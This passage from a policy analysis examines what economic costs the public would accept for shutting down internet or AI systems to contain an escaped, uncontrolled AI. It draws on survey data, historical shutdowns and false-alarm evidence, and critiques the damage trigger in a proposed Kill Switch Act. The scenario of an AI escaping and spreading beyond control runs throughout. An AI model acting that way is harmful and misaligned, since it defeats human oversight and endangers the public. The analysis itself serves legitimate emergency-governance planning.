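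None of the proposals included a cost, so the researchers could not work out how much money safety was worth to people. If every extra $100 a year in household costs had made people four percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, for example, a 12-point advantage for safety would have been worth about $300 a year. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a similar experiment with 45,135 people in six countries in 2024. It varied the number of countries taking part, who wrote the agreement, how it was enforced and which risks it covered, but also left out cost.

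A poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* included a price for hosting AI, though not for stopping it. Only 12 per cent of respondents supported a data centre if it would raise monthly energy bills by $50, or $600 a year. A week without the internet would cost about $650 per American household if the estimated $86 billion were spread evenly. People evidently notice a cost of this size, but the poll doesn't show whether they would accept it to stop an AI.

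Other surveys have measured how much people would have to be paid to give up digital services. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found in 2017 that the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, or around $340 a week, and about $8,400 to go without email for a year. In later work, Collis and Brynjolfsson found that users wanted an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month, which they scaled up to $97 billion a year for the United States. Most of this value does not appear in GDP, so people could resent an internet shutdown more than the lost output would suggest.

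Officials can learn from these answers what people would miss, but the surveys did not describe any danger that giving up the service would prevent. A useful survey would vary the danger, the chance that a shutdown would work, how long it would last and how much it would cost. Even then, people would probably say they would accept more hardship than they actually would, because they can answer a survey without enduring the hardship.

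### What governments have imposed

Governments have closed large parts of their economies before to protect people. The table compares four such cases, including the closure of European airspace after a volcano erupted in Iceland. The eruption had killed no one, unlike the September 2001 attacks.

| Measure | Duration | Cost | Deaths before the decision | Later reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace closure, September 2001 | About two days | Part of a $5 billion payment to airlines | Two planes had hit the World Trade Center and a third the Pentagon | Little objection to the closure itself |
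| European airspace closures, April 2010 | About six days | About $1.7 billion in lost airline revenue | None | Airlines objected within days, and regulators relaxed the rules |
| US COVID-19 response, from March 2020 | Weeks for many stay-at-home orders, over a year for some other limits | Nearly 4% of GDP, including people's own choices | About 200 in the United States and thousands abroad when California ordered people to stay at home | Protests, lawsuits and new limits on governors |
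| Japan's reactor shutdown, from 2011 | All reactors idle from September 2013 to August 2015 | About 0.7% of GDP in extra fuel in 2013 | More than 18,000 dead or missing from the earthquake and tsunami, none then attributed to radiation | Years of opposition to restarting |

**The 2001 closure of US airspace** is the closest precedent to what officials would hope for in an AI emergency. Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration. Less than an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, he ordered every aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 did. He did not wait for the president or for an estimate of the cost. The attackers' fourth and last plane crashed about 20 minutes later, so the two-day closure may not have prevented any further attack. Few people called it an overreaction, because nobody could have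 known at the time whether more attacks were coming.

Congress soon voted to give airlines $5 billion for their losses from the closure and from the fall in travel over the rest of the year. European airlines received no comparable payment in 2010. They flew test flights during the closure and argued that the ash was less dangerous than regulators thought. Regulators then allowed flights through low concentrations of ash while the volcano was still erupting. The airlines may have objected because no one had died, or because the volcano closures lasted longer and nobody promised to cover their losses.

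The losses countries suffered during COVID-19 are a misleading guide to how much loss a government can impose. Jones's 4 per cent includes the restaurant meals and flights that people gave up because they were afraid. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American areas with and without stay-at-home orders in spring 2020. They found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and that legal restrictions explained only seven of those points.

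This greatly changes the comparison with an internet shutdown. In today's American economy, 4 per cent of GDP is about $1.2 trillion, or around 14 weeks without the internet at the earlier estimate of $12.3 billion a day. If legal orders accounted for the same share of lost output as of lost visits, the government imposed only about $140 billion of that, or 11 days' worth. Other researchers have attributed more to the orders, so the $140 billion figure is rough. In an internet shutdown, the government would have to impose nearly all of the cost, because even frightened people would have little reason to disconnect voluntarily. Staying at home protected a person from the virus, whereas one family that disconnected its router would do almost nothing to stop an escaped AI.

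Americans also lost far less in the pandemic than economists thought preventing its deaths would be worth. Jones reports an early estimate, made with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, that avoiding the deaths would be worth 28 per cent of GDP. The estimate assumed a death rate of 0.44 per cent and a policy that would prevent every death, which no available policy could do. Jones says there is little reason to think that the 4 per cent loss was the right amount.

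**Japan** bore a smaller yearly cost for much longer. After the accident at Fukushima, operators shut the country's 54 reactors one by one, mostly for routine inspections rather than under a single order, and then could not get approval or local consent to restart them. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large electricity users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak use by 15 per cent. The government estimated that replacing nuclear power with imported fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion in 2013.

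The public mostly objected to ending the shutdown. Tens of thousands of people protested in Tokyo when two reactors restarted in 2012, and it took more than a decade for a major newspaper's poll to find a majority in favour of restarting reactors. Yet the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the shutdown raised electricity prices, which led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died in cold weather as a result than had died from the accident. These deaths attracted little attention because they were scattered and nobody could attribute a particular one to the shutdown.

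During an AI shutdown, the public might demand an early return to normal, as many Americans did in 2020, or might still refuse to let the systems be turned back on long after the danger had passed. A frightened public could make it easier to maintain containment until the uncontrolled AI was eradicated, but it could also keep a useful and harmless AI offline for years.

### What makes a cost acceptable

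A few cases that differ in so many ways can't establish a general law, but they suggest several things that probably affect whether people would accept a shutdown.

**Visible harm** seems to matter more than calculated risk. Americans accepted the grounding of every aircraft after watching the September 11 attacks on television, and many people became frightened of COVID-19 when they saw crowded hospitals in Italy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A president would therefore find it easier to order a shutdown after an AI disabled a children's hospital than after experts warned that it might kill everyone. However, a shutdown does the least damage if it is ordered early, when there is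 little visible harm.

**Short measures** are easier to bear and harder to organise against. A two-day closure ends before companies have prepared a lawsuit and while supermarkets and pharmacies still have stock. People may tolerate a longer measure if its daily effect is small, as in Japan, where the lights stayed on and the cost was spread over fuel bills. An internet shutdown that lasts more than a few days is neither short nor small in its daily effect.

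**Trust** affects whether people comply with measures they cannot judge for themselves. Researchers who compared 177 countries found fewer COVID-19 infections where people had more trust in their government and in one another. Trust may matter less for approving a policy in advance. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government had no clear effect on whether people wanted AI regulated. A government would need trust most when it asked people to give up their phones because of evidence it could not publish.

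Smith and colleagues report that in two of RAND's four exercises, some players asked how the public would react. At first they worried about panic. Later they also asked what people might do to protect themselves from the AI, since ordinary citizens might start disconnecting or destroying equipment on their own.

**A shared burden** looks fairer, and governments can spread part of it by paying compensation. Airlines that expected compensation had less reason to fight the 2001 closure. Sharing the burden between countries may also help. In the experiment by Gallego and colleagues, the strongest preference was for agreements with broad international participation. People might accept a week offline more readily if China and Europe were offline too. But some burdens are hard to share. A large company can wait a week for compensation, but a market trader who takes payment by phone might meanwhile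 be unable to buy food.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs gave safety less priority over innovation than others did. Officials and their advisers mostly belong to this group. They could therefore underestimate how much disruption the public would accept, or they could have more to lose from it themselves.

### False alarms

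Like the earlier calculation about waiting for proof, the decision rule can justify many shutdowns that turn out to be false alarms. The public would see the damage from each shutdown but not the catastrophe that might have happened.

In 1976 the US government acted on an uncertain warning of a pandemic. A new strain of swine flu had infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign because some of them had developed a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. Future officials could take his dismissal as a warning not to act early.

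Tornado warnings provide better statistical evidence, because the United States has issued so many and most have been false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A typical difference in that share between places was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Later surveys of how people respond to warnings have found more mixed results. People also only need to take shelter for a short time after a tornado warning, so a false alarm that cost them a week's wages might affect them more.

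The decision rule can include this effect. Let *F* be the harm that a false alarm does by making later shutdowns less likely to succeed. Officials should then act when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a real $10 trillion emergency, and that a false alarm makes a shutdown one percentage point less likely to work for the next three years, because companies hesitate or citizens evade it. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so *F* is $3 billion, twice the direct cost of closing a cloud region for a day. In the earlier example of the $10 billion threat, where a closure is 90 per cent likely to work, officials would now have to be about 38 per cent sure the threat is real, instead of 17 per cent.

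*F* could be smaller, or even negative, if the false alarm served as a rehearsal. Officials might discover that a phone number was wrong or that a hospital had no paper records, and fix the problem before a real emergency. A smaller *F* is more likely if officials say beforehand that they expect to be wrong some of the time, publish their evidence afterwards and compensate the people who lost most. The June order against Anthropic did little of this, so people who thought it was a mistake have no reason to trust the next order more.

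Waiting for proof can also damage public trust. If a government ignored a warning and the AI then caused a disaster, people might doubt the government's judgement even more than after a false alarm. Officials can limit both risks by starting with measures that are easy to reverse and keeping wider shutdowns for when the evidence is stronger.

### The Kill Switch Act's $100 million trigger

Lieu's bill is the clearest recent indication of how much damage American legislators might require before officials can act. One of its four triggers is an unintended action by an AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. These two thresholds happen to be equal at the usual $10 million value of a statistical life.

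That is very little compared with the cost of a large shutdown. At the rates estimated earlier:

- the outage in Amazon's northern Virginia region cost American companies $100 million in about two hours or less;
- a national internet shutdown in the United States would cost that much in about 12 minutes;
- a global one would cost that much in about three minutes.

The bill does not authorise any of these measures, because DHS could give orders only about a company's own AI system. Even its strongest order, to shut that system down, could cost far more than the $100 million trigger if customers had no substitute. In the earlier invented example, losing all AI would cost the United States $1.2 billion a day if the economy depended on it lightly and $17 billion a day if it depended on it heavily. Shutting down a system that handled a third of that work would cost between $400 million and $5.7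 billion a day. The cost would reach $100 million in six hours at the lower rate and in 25 minutes at the higher one.

A low trigger can still be sensible, because the first $100 million of damage is evidence of what the AI might do next. Officials cannot undo that damage with a shutdown, so they should compare its cost with the damage still to come. If a shutdown would cost $1 billion and was 90 per cent likely to work against an AI that was certainly dangerous, it would be worth ordering only if the AI would otherwise do at least another $1.1 billion of damage, 11 times the amount that triggered the power.

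The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not require anyone to compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm from the AI. Its proportionality rule concerns only the incident, not the harm the order would cause. DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules on what companies must be able to do, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders. It sets no limit on the damage an order may cause. A secretary could obey the bill and still order a shutdown that did much more harm than the AI would have done.

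Under a strict cost-benefit test, officials could spend the first hours arguing about numbers that nobody knows. Congress could instead let DHS order a shutdown immediately for a day or two, and require a published estimate of the costs and the remaining danger before DHS extended the order. By then companies would know which customers had lost service, and investigators might know whether the AI had spread. The estimate would still be rough, but people affected by the shutdown would at least learn what officials expected it to achieve.
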